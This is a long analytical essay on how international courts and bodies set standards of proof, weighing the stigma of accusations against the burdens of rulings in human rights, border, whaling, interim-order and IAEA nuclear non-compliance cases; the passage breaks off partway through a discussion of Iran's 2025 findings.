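In 1971 police in Northern Ireland interrogated fourteen people using the "five techniques": hooding, forced standing against a wall, continuous noise, sleep deprivation, and deprivation of food and drink. Ireland brought a case against the United Kingdom over these and many other alleged abuses. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they reached the European Court, heard a hundred witnesses and required proof "beyond reasonable doubt". Ireland argued that this standard was too rigid and that, once there was a plausible case against a state, the state should bear the risk of losing if it did not help to establish the truth.

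The European Court of Human Rights (1978) kept the Commission's standard but softened it a little. Proof could come from "sufficiently strong, clear and concordant inferences", and judges should consider how the parties behaved when the Commission was collecting evidence. The judges regretted that Britain had not always helped the Commission as it should have. They did not explain why a court that cannot convict anyone should use the language of criminal trials.

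The judges mentioned the "special stigma" of the word "torture" when classifying the five techniques, not when explaining the high standard of proof. The European Convention on Human Rights bans both torture and "inhuman or degrading treatment", and the Court had to decide which the techniques were. The Commission had unanimously called them torture, and Britain did not contest this before the Court. The judges nevertheless reserved the word for deliberate inhuman treatment that causes "very serious and cruel suffering", and held that the techniques were inhuman and degrading but not torture. Nobody disputed what the police had done, so the standard of proof did not affect this decision.

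The standard also did not depend on how shameful the allegation was. The Commission applied it even to a man who alleged what it called "comparatively trivial beatings", and found his account proved although five members of the security forces denied it. It rejected the account of another man with superficial injuries, because he might have received them after his release.

So the European Court of Human Rights used stigma to define torture, not to decide how much proof of it to require. Britain escaped the worst label but still lost the case, much as Uganda did when the International Court of Justice decided not to call its invasion aggression. Judge Evrigenis objected to this use of stigma in a separate opinion. He argued that the drafters had added "inhuman or degrading treatment" to protect more people, not to move milder forms of torture into a less shameful category.

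Britain plainly cared about more than money. It had settled several of the victims' civil claims, some for only a few hundred pounds, and had promised never to use the five techniques again. It still asked the Court not to rule on the violations it no longer contested, arguing that the Commission's findings were already well known. The judges refused, partly because their judgments also develop the law. Ireland cared about the label too, and decades later asked the Court to revise the judgment and call the techniques torture. The Court rejected the request in 2018, as the case entry *The Republic of Ireland v The United Kingdom* records.

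### Nachova v. Bulgaria: a killing and its motive

On 19 July 1996 Bulgarian military police shot dead two Roma conscripts who had run away from an army construction crew. According to the European Roma Rights Centre's *Nachova and Others v Bulgaria* (2005), the authorities knew that the men were unarmed and not dangerous. The shooting took place in daylight in a largely Roma neighbourhood. A chamber of the European Court unanimously found that racism had tainted both the shootings and the official investigation, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nachova v. Bulgaria*.

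Bulgaria asked for a rehearing before the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest panel. The Grand Chamber voted eleven to six to overturn the finding that racial hatred had motivated the killings, the European Roma Rights Centre reports in *European Court of Human Rights Confirms Racial Discrimination*. It refused to make Bulgaria prove that the motive was not racist, but held Bulgaria responsible for the deaths and for failing to investigate whether racism had played a part.

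In *Case of Nachova and Others v. Bulgaria* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights explained that its "beyond reasonable doubt" standard differs from the one national courts use to decide criminal guilt. How persuaded the judges must be depends on the facts, the nature of the allegation and the right at stake. The court said it also took into account how serious it is to rule that a state has violated fundamental rights.

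That last remark is the closest the European Court comes to the stigma rationale in these cases. But it applies to every ruling that a state has violated fundamental rights, so it cannot explain why a racist killing should need more proof than an unjustified one. The nature of the allegation might explain the difference, but the judges did not say which way it should count. An accusation of racist killing is unusually shaming, which could be a reason to require more proof. But the court could also have reason to require less, because motive is unusually hard to prove and victims of racist violence have a strong interest in having it officially recognized.

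The finding of racist motive could have failed because of stigma, since Bulgaria was responsible for the deaths whatever the motive, and the finding would have added a good deal of shame but probably little financial cost. But it could also have failed because the motive was much harder to prove than the killing, even if the judges gave no thought to Bulgaria's reputation. Everyone knew who had fired the shots, and the only dispute was about what the gunmen were thinking. In *Anguelova v. Bulgaria*, an earlier case about the death of a Roma youth, Judge Bonello had already protested that nothing in the Convention requires victims to prove ethnic prejudice beyond reasonable doubt.

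### Merabishvili v. Georgia: hidden political motives

Article 18 of the European Convention forbids governments from restricting a right for any purpose the Convention does not allow. Applicants often use it to accuse a government of jailing an opponent under the pretext of an ordinary criminal case. For several years the Court demanded stronger proof for this accusation of bad faith than for others. In a 2011 case brought by the Russian oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky, it assumed that states act in good faith, applied "a very exacting standard of proof" and asked for "incontrovertible and direct proof".

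Such proof rarely exists. An earlier applicant had won because a written agreement, endorsed by a government minister, linked dropping the charges against him to the sale of his media company, but most governments avoid leaving such evidence. Judge Kūris of the European Court of Human Rights complained that applicants needed "cast-iron, even diamond proof". In another separate opinion, three judges thought the burden practically impossible to meet. They proposed that once an applicant had made a plausible case, the government should have to answer it.

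The Court changed its approach in the case of Ivane Merabishvili, a leading Georgian opposition politician whom a court ordered detained in May 2013. He said the authorities wanted to keep him out of politics. He also said that guards secretly took him from his cell that December to see the chief prosecutor, who pressed him for information about a former prime minister's death and a former president's bank accounts. Georgia denied that the meeting took place and argued that only incontrovertible evidence could overcome the presumption of good faith.

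The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights disagreed and saw no reason to require direct proof or "apply a special standard of proof". The judges thought their earlier decisions had confused two questions, whether a hidden purpose existed and whether it was the main one. They would now answer both using their ordinary approach to evidence, which still requires proof beyond reasonable doubt but allows inferences. A government would breach Article 18 only if the hidden purpose was predominant. Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog about the Court, calls this "an entirely new standard", but it was a new legal test, applied with the usual standard of proof.

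The change probably decided part of the case, because the evidence would hardly have counted as "incontrovertible and direct". Merabishvili did not show that the main purpose of his detention was to keep him out of politics, but the judges found that the main purpose had, over time, become to obtain information from him, as Agenda.ge, a Georgian news site, reported. They held that Georgia had violated Article 18, according to the European Court of Human Rights' summary, *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017). Nobody had a written order or a recording of the meeting. In an earlier judgment in the case, a smaller panel had relied on Merabishvili's detailed account, its partial confirmation by an official who soon lost her job, and the authorities' failure to provide the prison's camera footage.

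In 2017 the Court stopped requiring special proof of political persecution, although the accusation remained just as shaming. This is hard to reconcile with the stigma rationale. If the earlier judges had been protecting states' reputations, later judges decided that the ordinary standard protected those reputations enough.

The shamefulness of the motive still matters, but now as part of the legal test, because the judges consider how reprehensible the hidden purpose was when deciding which purpose was predominant. They did not say whether a worse motive makes a violation easier or harder to find. In *Case of Merabishvili v. Georgia*, eight judges who dissented in part, including Raimondi and Spano, took this part of the judgment to mean that Article 18 applies only in "the most serious of cases". On their reading, a discreditable motive helps the applicant, because there is no violation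 without one. Under the stigma rationale, a more shameful accusation would instead count in the government's favour.

### One standard for every accusation against Russia

On 9 July 2025, in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for shooting down passenger flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. It also found widespread abuses during the war, including torture as a coordinated state policy. The court again required proof "beyond reasonable doubt". The judges relied heavily on facts reported by a United Nations commission of inquiry, which needed only "reasonable grounds" for its findings, but they applied their own standard to those facts. Russia took no part in this stage of the case, and the judges held that its refusal to cooperate was itself a breach of the Convention.

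The court announced a single standard of proof for all the accusations. These included the torture of prisoners, as well as much less shaming matters such as the accreditation rules for journalists and the suppression of the Ukrainian language in schools. If the court had set its standard according to the stigma of each accusation, it would presumably have set a lower one for at least the mildest.

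Under the threshold formula, one standard might still make sense. If an accusation is ten times as grave in every respect, the harms in the first worked example become 60, 30 and 10, and the threshold stays at 0.90. The formula does not explain why the shared threshold should be as high as "beyond reasonable doubt", and the Court has not explained it either.

The judges had used a lower standard earlier, when they decided which complaints to admit for a full hearing. Admitting a complaint condemned nobody, so the lower standard fits the stigma rationale. But admission also imposed little on Russia beyond having to defend itself, so the burden rationale predicts a lower standard too.

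The final judgment may have little further practical effect on Russia. The Court postponed its decision on compensation, and Russia had already left the Convention. The Kremlin's spokesman said that Moscow considered the judgment void and would ignore it, according to the news report *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine*. If courts responded to such statements by lowering the standard of proof for governments that claim not to care about condemnation, states that defy the courts would have less protection against mistaken findings. Every government would also have a reason to appear to care about condemnation, so that the higher standard would apply to it.

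## Borders and halted programmes: heavy losses without a serious accusation

Most of the human rights cases combined a shaming accusation with a fairly small loss. Border disputes usually involve no accusation, but a state can permanently lose land, fishing grounds or oil. Courts should therefore require strong proof in these disputes if their reason for requiring it is what a state could lose, but accept ordinary proof if their only reason is stigma.

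### The rocks off Jersey

The Minquiers and the Ecrehos are two groups of islets and rocks between the British island of Jersey and the French coast. France and the United Kingdom each claimed to have owned them since the Middle Ages, and they agreed to ask the International Court of Justice which country owned each group. Their question ruled out the possibility that the islets belonged to nobody or to both countries jointly. In *The Minquiers and Ecrehos Case* (1953), the Court said that each side had to prove its own title and that it would determine which had "the more convincing proof".

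The medieval treaties between the English and French kings were no help, because they divided up islands without saying which ones. The judges looked instead at who had governed the islets. Jersey's courts had heard criminal cases from the Ecrehos since 1826 and held inquests on bodies found there. Jersey had also taxed the fishermen's huts and opened a customs house. France had lit and buoyed the waters around the Minquiers for more than 75 years, but the buoys lay outside the reefs and helped ships avoid them, so they did not show that France meant to rule the islets. In 1820 the French ambassador had sent London a chart that marked the Minquiers as British. France first claimed the Ecrehos in 1886 and the Minquiers in 1888. After weighing the "relative strength of the opposing claims", the judges unanimously awarded both groups to the United Kingdom.

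The stronger of two claims can still fail the ordinary civil standard, which requires a claim to be more likely right than wrong. Suppose the judges had thought the British claim 40 per cent likely to be right and the French claim 35 per cent, with a 25 per cent chance that nobody owned the rocks. The British claim would have been stronger but probably wrong. Because the two governments had excluded the possibility that nobody owned the rocks, the stronger claim also had to meet the civil standard.

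In *Oil Platforms* the judges could refuse to choose between Iran and Iraq because they only had to rule on the American defence. But a court that rejects both claims to an island leaves the dispute unresolved.

France's permanent loss of territory on ordinary proof is consistent with the burden rationale, because the United Kingdom stood to lose the same territory. In the threshold formula, *S* is zero because nobody is accused of anything. *B* is the harm to France if the judges wrongly accept the British claim, and *H* is the harm to the United Kingdom if they wrongly reject it. If the rocks matter equally to both countries, *B* and *H* are equal and the threshold is 0.5, however valuable the rocks are. A heavy burden therefore calls for heightened proof only when one of the two possible mistakes would do more harm than the other.

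Bills explains the Court's approach to borders in much the same way. She examined 31 boundary disputes and thinks the standard in most of them is close to the balance of probabilities, although the judges usually speak of "sufficient" and sometimes "convincing" evidence. These cases involve overlapping claims rather than allegations of fault, and the risk of error falls fairly evenly on the two sides. She adds that the evidence is often old and incomplete, so a strict standard could prevent the judges from reaching any decision.

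### A boundary nobody wrote down

The Court asks for stronger proof when one state says that the other has already agreed to a boundary, but not in writing. In a dispute with Nicaragua over the Caribbean Sea, Honduras argued that Nicaragua had accepted a "traditional" boundary along the 15th parallel without a written agreement. It relied on oil concessions, fishing practice and sworn witness statements.

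In *Territorial and Maritime Dispute* (2007), the International Court of Justice held that evidence of a tacit agreement "must be compelling", because a permanent maritime boundary is "a matter of grave importance" and agreement to one "is not easily to be presumed". The first reason is a version of the burden rationale. The second seems to be the improbability rationale, since governments seldom settle a permanent boundary without signing something.

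Honduras's evidence was weak. Some witnesses had mentioned the 15th parallel, but the judges treated this as personal opinion. Nicaragua had granted oil concessions without fixing their northern limit, which kept its position on the boundary open. The parallel seemed to matter to both countries for some purposes between 1961 and 1977, but the judges thought this period was too short. They also warned that a line two countries use to share fish, or to keep the peace temporarily, is not necessarily a legal border.

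The most damaging evidence came from Honduras itself. In 1982 the Nicaraguan coastguard captured four Honduran fishing boats, and Honduras protested that they had been on its side of a line both countries recognised. When Nicaragua denied this, the Honduran foreign minister replied that a traditionally accepted line existed, but agreed that the maritime border "has not been legally delimited". Given that letter, Honduras might well have lost under the ordinary civil standard too.

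The strict requirement protected each government from being held to a bargain it had never made. Being held to one would be a burden, separate from the value of the fish and oil. The requirement didn't protect either country from losing sea, because once the judges had rejected the 15th parallel, they had to draw a boundary of their own. Bekker and Stanic (2007), in *The ICJ Awards Sovereignty over Four Caribbean Sea Islands to Honduras*, report that the judges fixed it by fourteen votes to three and unanimously gave Honduras four disputed islands.

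The judges called a boundary "grave" in this judgment, although having one is not shameful. So when the same Court refers to the "exceptional gravity" of a charge in the genocide cases, it may partly mean that a lot depends on the answer. That makes the word "gravity" weaker evidence that the Court demands stronger proof because of stigma, though stigma may still be relevant to genocide.

According to Bills, the Court has kept the requirement of compelling evidence in later cases. It found such evidence in the 2014 case between Peru and Chile, because the two countries had confirmed their understanding in a later written agreement. It found none in the case between Somalia and Kenya.

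### The lighthouse on Pedra Branca

The Court used its strongest language about territory in a case about Pedra Branca, a small island at the entrance to the Straits of Singapore that Malaysia calls Pulau Batu Puteh. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the island is uninhabited and half the size of a football field. Singapore had operated a lighthouse there for more than 130 years without protest from Malaysia.

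The judges found that in 1844 the island had belonged to the Sultan of Johor, whose rights later passed to Malaysia. Singapore could therefore win only if Johor or Malaysia had since given up the island. No treaty recorded a transfer, so Singapore had to rely on the two sides' conduct over more than a century. The judges held that any such transfer "must be manifested clearly and without any doubt". They required this because of the importance of stable and certain sovereignty, especially where one state would in effect be abandoning part of its territory.

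This is close to the language of a criminal trial, though neither country was accused of anything. It is the clearest sign so far that judges can want near-certainty for reasons unrelated to blame.

The burden on Malaysia does not fully explain the strict standard, though. Malaysia stood to lose an island it had once owned, but Singapore stood to lose one it had run for generations. If "without any doubt" means a probability of 0.95, the formula implies that wrongly moving this border would be 19 times as bad as wrongly leaving it in place, which is hard to believe for one small island. The ratio is more plausible for a rule covering every border, because if a state could easily lose territory by staying silent, governments would have to protest whenever a neighbour put up a buoy or repaired a lighthouse. This burden on states in general justifies the strict standard, but the formula omits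 it unless *B* includes harm to countries outside the case.

The evidence about Pedra Branca's history was thin. The International Court of Justice found nothing to suggest that the British told Johor when they chose the island for the lighthouse in 1847. The British may have thought they already had permission, or that Johor had no rights there, and the judges could not tell which. The Temenggong of Johor, a powerful local chief, visited the island in 1850, nine days after a ceremony to lay the foundation stone. He stayed for two days and spent his free time fishing. The records show no other visit by him, the Sultan or their successors.

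In *Sovereignty over Pedra Branca/Pulau Batu Puteh, Middle Rocks and South Ledge* (2008), the International Court of Justice awarded Pedra Branca to Singapore by twelve votes to four, largely because of a 1953 letter from Johor and what followed it. The Colonial Secretary of Singapore had written to ask about the island's status, and the acting State Secretary of Johor replied that Johor "does not claim ownership of Pedra Branca". The judges drew no conclusion about sovereignty from the building of the lighthouse.

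*Joint dissenting opinion of Judges Simma and Abraham* (2008) accepts the strict test but argues that Singapore had not met it. By the Court's own reasoning, Johor still owned the island in 1953, so the official who signed the letter had made a mistake. The majority agreed that the letter did not itself transfer the island. Singapore had not claimed it either in the earlier letter, which only asked for information. The judges also complain that the majority never chose between a tacit agreement and Johor's silent acceptance as the legal basis for the transfer, and fear that the judgment could become a "dangerous precedent".

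The majority also could not date the transfer. The dissenters rightly did not think this mattered in itself, since one can be sure that something changed gradually without knowing when the change was complete. Their point about the letter is stronger, because an official's mistaken belief about who owns an island is some evidence that his government had stopped caring about it, but leaves plenty of room for doubt.

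Bills classes this case among those that required only "sufficient" evidence, which is probably a more accurate description of what the majority did than its own words. The case is therefore good evidence that judges see a reason to require near-certainty where nobody is blamed, but not that they insist on it. The Court seems to have been stricter with Nigeria a few years earlier. Simma and Abraham recall that it gave no legal effect to Nigeria's acts of government in territory to which Cameroon had an older title, because Cameroon had not accepted the loss.

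After Malaysia lost Pedra Branca, its foreign minister called the ruling "a win-win situation". Malaysia had won Middle Rocks, a smaller feature nearby, so he had some reason to be pleased, but a minister would be very unlikely to say this after losing a genocide case.

### Bills's open-close model

Bills builds her thesis on a comparison between the border cases and the grave charges. She also compares the border cases with 20 cases about breaches of international law that the Court did not treat as grave. The last column of the table is not part of her scheme.

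| Type of case | Evidence required, on Bills's reading | Does losing imply blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide | Fully conclusive | Yes, very severe |
| Unlawful use of force | Conclusive or convincing | Yes |
| Other breaches of international law | Convincing | Yes, usually milder |
| Tacit agreement on a boundary | Compelling | No |
| Other boundary disputes | About the balance of probabilities | No |

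Bills calls her explanation an "open-close" model. The Court's discretion is open because its rules contain almost nothing about proof, so the judges can consider the interests of the parties, how hard the evidence is to get, fairness, and the Court's role in keeping the peace. That discretion closes because the Court can only hear states that have consented to its jurisdiction, and it needs them to regard its judgments as legitimate. The judges therefore become cautious and demand more proof when the stakes for states are high, and are more pragmatic when the stakes are lower.

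Bills counts legal, political and reputational consequences together as state interests, so both stigma and burden matter in the model. This makes the model realistic but hard to use for separating the effects of the two. A court that raised the standard of proof only because of stigma and one that raised it only because of reparations would both look sensitive to state interests.

Border disputes also complicate the model. Few things matter more to a government than territory, so a court that simply became more cautious as the stakes rose would demand very strong proof before awarding any. Bills answers that the risk of error in a border dispute falls evenly on both sides. This is a good answer, but it shifts the explanation from how much is at stake to how the stakes are divided. The same question arises with grave charges. Bosnia was also a state and had asked for the ordinary civil standard,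 so a court that wanted to please states would still have had to choose between the two sides, and it favoured the accused state.

The row for tacit agreements shows that the Court can require stronger proof even when no state is accused of wrongdoing. Bills thinks "compelling" evidence of such an agreement comes close to the "convincing" evidence that the Court requires for ordinary breaches of international law. So a state that says its neighbour silently accepted a boundary needs almost as much proof as one that says its neighbour broke a treaty.

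A shaming accusation does not always bring the highest standard of proof either. Ukraine sued Russia under treaties on terrorist financing and racial discrimination. Russia argued that an accusation of "a campaign of cultural erasure" was so grave that Ukraine needed fully conclusive evidence. In 2024 the judges disagreed and required only convincing evidence. They explained that the terrorism allegations were not as grave as allegations of genocide. Even under this lower standard, they rejected most of Ukraine's case, but they held that Russia had failed to investigate some suspected terrorist financing and that its school system in occupied Crimea violated the treaty on racial discrimination.

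An earlier case concerned Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled. On Bills's reading, the judges wanted convincing evidence that he had been mistreated in custody but accepted less for his unlawful detention and expulsion. This fits the stigma rationale, since mistreatment is the more shaming charge. But the judges did not count even torture among the "grave" charges that need conclusive proof. Bills concludes that gravity alone cannot explain the differences, and suspects that the judges also lower the standard when victims would struggle to get evidence.

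### Orders that come before the judgment

A court can impose a heavy burden long before it decides who is right. An interim order requires a state to do something, or to stop doing it, until the judges rule on the case. The International Court of Justice held in 2001 that its interim orders are legally binding.

The claimant needs little proof to get such an order. The judges must think, at least at first sight, that they probably have jurisdiction. The rights the claimant wants to protect must be plausible, a requirement the Court first spelled out in 2009, and the order must have some connection with those rights. The matter must also be urgent, meaning there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment.

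Plausibility is a much lower threshold than "more likely than not", so a right can be plausible even if the judges suspect that the claimant will eventually lose. Urgency concerns what may happen if the judges wait, not whether the accused state has done anything wrong. A claimant with an uncertain case may therefore get an order if it has a great deal to fear in the next few years, but without that danger even a claimant with an excellent case should not get one.

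**Nuclear Tests.** France had been testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific since 1966. Australia and New Zealand sued in May 1973 over the radioactive fallout. France called the fallout negligible, denied that the Court had jurisdiction and refused to take part. In June the judges ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries' territory. They did so without finding that the fallout was harmful, on the ground that the scientific information did not rule out irreparable damage.

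The judges had thus ordered a nuclear power to interrupt part of its weapons programme because they thought harm was possible. France ignored the order and carried out more atmospheric tests that summer and in 1974. It then announced that it would test underground in future. In December 1974 the judges held that this promise was binding and that they had nothing left to decide, so they never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful.

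The *Southern Bluefin Tuna* dispute arose when Japan, Australia and New Zealand, which had shared out catches of an overfished species of tuna, could no longer agree on new quotas. Japan began catching extra fish under what it called an experimental fishing programme, to learn more about the stock. Australia and New Zealand thought the experiment endangered the fish, and asked for an order from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a court set up under the United Nations treaty on the oceans.

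In August 1999 the tribunal admitted that it could not settle the scientific dispute. It concluded that the uncertainty called for caution, and ordered all three countries to keep to the last quotas they had agreed. Japan could continue the experiment only if the others consented or if the fish it caught counted towards its quota. Japan lost the most from the order, but the order also applied to the two claimants, and the tribunal did not say that Japan had done anything wrong. A year later, the arbitrators who were to decide the underlying dispute found that they had no jurisdiction and cancelled the order.

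**Ukraine v. Russia.** When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it said it was stopping a genocide in the east of the country. Ukraine sued under the Genocide Convention within days, in a separate case from the one about terrorism and racial discrimination. It argued that there had been no genocide and that Russia could not use the treaty to justify war. On 16 March the International Court of Justice ordered Russia, by thirteen votes to two, to suspend its military operations immediately.

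The judges said they had seen no evidence to support the Russian allegation, and doubted that the treaty allowed one country to invade another to prevent genocide. They therefore found it plausible that Ukraine had a right not to be attacked for this purpose. People were dying every day, so urgency was easy to show. Russia rejected the order and went on fighting. In February 2024 the judges decided they had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claim that the invasion violated the Genocide Convention. They kept only the question of whether Ukraine itself had committed genocide.

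No court went on to uphold the claim that had justified the order in any of these three disputes. Two failed for lack of jurisdiction, and the third ended with a promise. This shows that a state may have to give up something important on the basis of a claim that no court ever confirms, though it does not mean that the orders were mistakes.

The usual defence of interim orders is that they are temporary and leave the merits open. Both points lower the threshold in the formula. An order that leaves the merits open should carry little stigma, so *S* is small. A temporary loss is usually smaller than a permanent one, so *B* is smaller. And because judges may act only against irreparable harm, *H* tends to be large. If a pause causes a loss of 1 and would prevent a harm of 9, the threshold is 0.10, well below the ordinary civil standard. The same reasoning would support a temporary, but not a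 lasting, halt to AI training on fairly weak evidence.

The defence is weaker when the case takes a long time. Bosnia obtained its interim order against Serbia in 1993, and the judgment came in 2007. Some temporary losses are also permanent in effect. A fishing fleet cannot recover a missed season, and an army that stops advancing may face stronger defences when it resumes.

Leaving the merits open does not always prevent stigma either. Bills points out that the press reported the first interim order in South Africa's genocide case against Israel as a "ruling" on acts of genocide, although the judges had only taken a preliminary view of the facts. When someone justifies weak proof on the ground that an order is temporary, some readers will probably still treat the order as a verdict.

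### Whaling in the Antarctic

The 2014 judgment against Japan's Antarctic whaling was final, so nobody could justify a low standard of proof by saying the order was temporary. The International Whaling Commission had stopped commercial whaling in the 1980s, but the whaling treaty lets governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. In 2005 Japan started a research programme, JARPA II, under which it planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, and it sold the meat. Australia sued, arguing that the programme was commercial whaling presented as research.

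That was an accusation of bad faith, and proving it would have meant showing what Japanese officials really wanted. The International Court of Justice avoided that question by applying an objective test. It asked whether Japan had designed and carried out the programme reasonably, given its stated research aims. The programme could still count as research if officials had other motives, such as keeping a whaling industry alive, but the research aims alone had to justify killing that number of whales.

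Japan failed this test. It had not properly explained why it needed so many whales, and had hardly considered whether it could get the information without killing them. Its catches fell far below the targets, partly because protesters interfered with the fleet, yet it kept the same research aims and claimed to be still getting useful results. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales and could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. The judges held by twelve votes to four that JARPA II did not qualify for the research exception and that Japan had therefore violated the rules on commercial whaling. They ordered Japan to cancel its permits for the programme and issue no more.

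The judges did not announce any standard of proof. According to Bills, they weighed the scientific testimony by whether it was internally coherent and matched what Japan had actually done, and drew inferences from that. They wrote of what the evidence "suggests", "indicates" or "shows", and none of these words implies a heightened standard of proof.

The whaling case counts against the burden rationale more clearly than the border cases do, because the two sides' losses do not simply cancel out. Australia did not stand to lose anything comparable to Japan's loss if the whaling continued. Either the judges thought the harm to whales and to the treaty was serious enough to balance Japan's loss, or they did not consider the consequences of a mistake at all. The burden on Japan was also lighter than it first appears, because the order ended one programme and left Japan free to design a better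 one. The judges expected Japan to take their reasons into account if it did.

The objective test also reduced the stigma. The judges found that Japan had broken the treaty, but they did not call its scientists frauds or its government dishonest. They could compare a published research plan with the published results, whereas the European Court of Human Rights, when it looked for hidden motives in Georgia, had to infer what officials wanted from scattered evidence. Some dissenters thought this was unfair because the majority had in effect made Japan justify its programme, when a state should be presumed to act in good faith. The objection has some force, since the accused state had to explain its sample sizes, but only Japan knew how it had chosen them.

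Japan said it was deeply disappointed and would comply. It killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In October 2015 it excluded disputes about living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. A few weeks later its fleet sailed for the Antarctic under a new research programme, with a target of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 Japan left the International Whaling Commission, gave up Antarctic whaling and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

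Japan obeyed the judgment and then prevented anyone from bringing it before the Court over whaling again. Bills's model assumes that judges are careful with states partly because judges depend on states' consent. Japan's response suggests that judges have reason to be careful about imposing heavy losses even when their condemnation is mild.

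## Nuclear inspections and health emergencies: findings of danger and what they cost

The International Court of Justice had to find that Japan had broken a treaty before it could end the whaling programme. Some international bodies can announce a danger, or say that they cannot rule one out, without finding that anyone broke a rule, but the state concerned may still suffer serious consequences.

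### Accusing a state, or declining to vouch for it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the nuclear programmes of states that have promised under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Those states accept "safeguards", which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to bombs.

If inspections are unsatisfactory, the agency can find a state in "non-compliance", which is a finding of wrongdoing. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, describes it as a material breach of the safeguards agreement, serious enough to report to the United Nations Security Council. Or the agency can say that it cannot give assurance that a programme is exclusively peaceful. This describes what the inspectors know and does not in itself accuse the state of wrongdoing.

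Inspectors report to the IAEA's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. Under the agency's Statute, the Board can find a state in non-compliance by a majority of those voting, and it must then report the finding to the Security Council. The Director General usually makes the milder statement himself. The governors are diplomats with instructions from their governments, and Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, writes that every case has been politically controversial.

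The Statute does not set a standard of proof or define non-compliance, and people who know the system disagree about what the Board requires. In the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, the former diplomat Peter Jenkins concludes from five past findings that governors have been satisfied with evidence, or even just grounds for suspicion. Carlson thinks the Board can infer diversion from material whose purpose is unknown only if it has enough evidence that diversion is more likely than not. An international commission on disarmament complained in 2009 that the agency in practice required stronger proof than its agreements do.

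Nuclear safeguards agreements set a very low standard of proof. Paragraph 19 of the standard agreement lets the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency report a state when the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". According to Carlson, the drafters doubted that inspectors could ever prove a diversion, so they let the Board act on remaining suspicion once the state had had every reasonable chance to reassure it. If a state has failed to declare nuclear material, he thinks the state must show that the failure had nothing to do with weapons.

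If inspectors vouch for a programme only when they are 95 per cent sure that no nuclear material has been diverted, they will withhold their assurance from a state that is 90 per cent likely to be innocent. The doubt then counts against the state, whereas before the International Court of Justice it would defeat the accuser.

### South Korea, 2004

On 23 August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier. The Director General's report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), states that South Korean scientists had also tried to separate plutonium in 1982 and had made about 154 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s, all without telling the inspectors. The laser experiments produced only 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, but some of it was enriched to 77 per cent, not far below the roughly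 90 per cent used in weapons.

South Korea had also been evasive. Inspectors had found traces of plutonium in samples taken in 1997, but South Korea did not admit the separation experiment until March 2004. It twice refused to let inspectors visit the laser laboratory and kept saying that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material. It disclosed the enrichment only in its first declaration under an "additional protocol", an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

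The Board did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council. In a conclusion published by the IAEA (2004), the chair called the failure to report the experiments "of serious concern". She added that the quantities were not significant, that nothing indicated the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating actively.

South Korea had admitted most of the facts, so the standard of proof cannot explain this mild result. The Board withheld the term "non-compliance", as the International Court of Justice withheld "aggression" in Uganda's case. Findlay reports that the agency's lawyers saw no difference between "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply". If they were right, the Board made the same accusation in substance but avoided the official term and the referral that goes with it. South Korea still suffered some embarrassment, since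 The Irish Times' *UN rebukes South Korea for atomic work* reported the conclusion as a rebuke.

### Iran, 2005

Iran's case began in 2002 with allegations that it was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. By November 2003 the Director General had reported a series of breaches. The Board put off a finding of non-compliance because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had offered to suspend uranium enrichment and related work.

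Iran later resumed some of that work. On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005). The resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), bases the finding on failures already reported in 2003. The evidence was therefore almost two years old, and the main change since then was diplomatic.

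In the same resolution, the Board also said that Iran's history of concealment, among other things, had left an "absence of confidence" that the programme was exclusively peaceful, and that this raised questions for the Security Council. A separate article of the Statute lets the agency notify the Council of such questions without finding a breach. The Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006.

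South Korea voted for the finding against Iran ten months after avoiding one itself. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that the IAEA treated similar conduct very differently. South Korea had used 3.5 kilograms of uranium metal in its secret enrichment experiments, and Iran 8 kilograms of uranium in comparable ones. According to the Arms Control Association, South Korea had also run a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, which it gave up under American pressure.

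The usual defence is that the Board was judging danger more than guilt. *Staying Credible* explains that governors asked whether a case had implications for international peace and security. In South Korea they saw experiments that had ended and no evidence that the government wanted to be able to make weapons. In Iran they saw a policy of concealment and a growing enrichment programme. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that whether the Board made a finding against a state depended partly on something other than the breach. Even Jenkins thinks that a formal finding against South Korea would have set a more useful precedent.

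Neither nuclear inspections nor health emergencies fit well with the idea that stigma is a reason to demand stronger proof. A finding of non-compliance is among the most damaging an international body can make about a state, yet governments can adopt it by simple majority on evidence that would probably not satisfy a court. Governments do seem to care about stigma and its consequences, but they have responded by choosing when to use the term rather than by demanding stronger proof.

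### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against (AFP, *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025).

The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), contains three separate findings:

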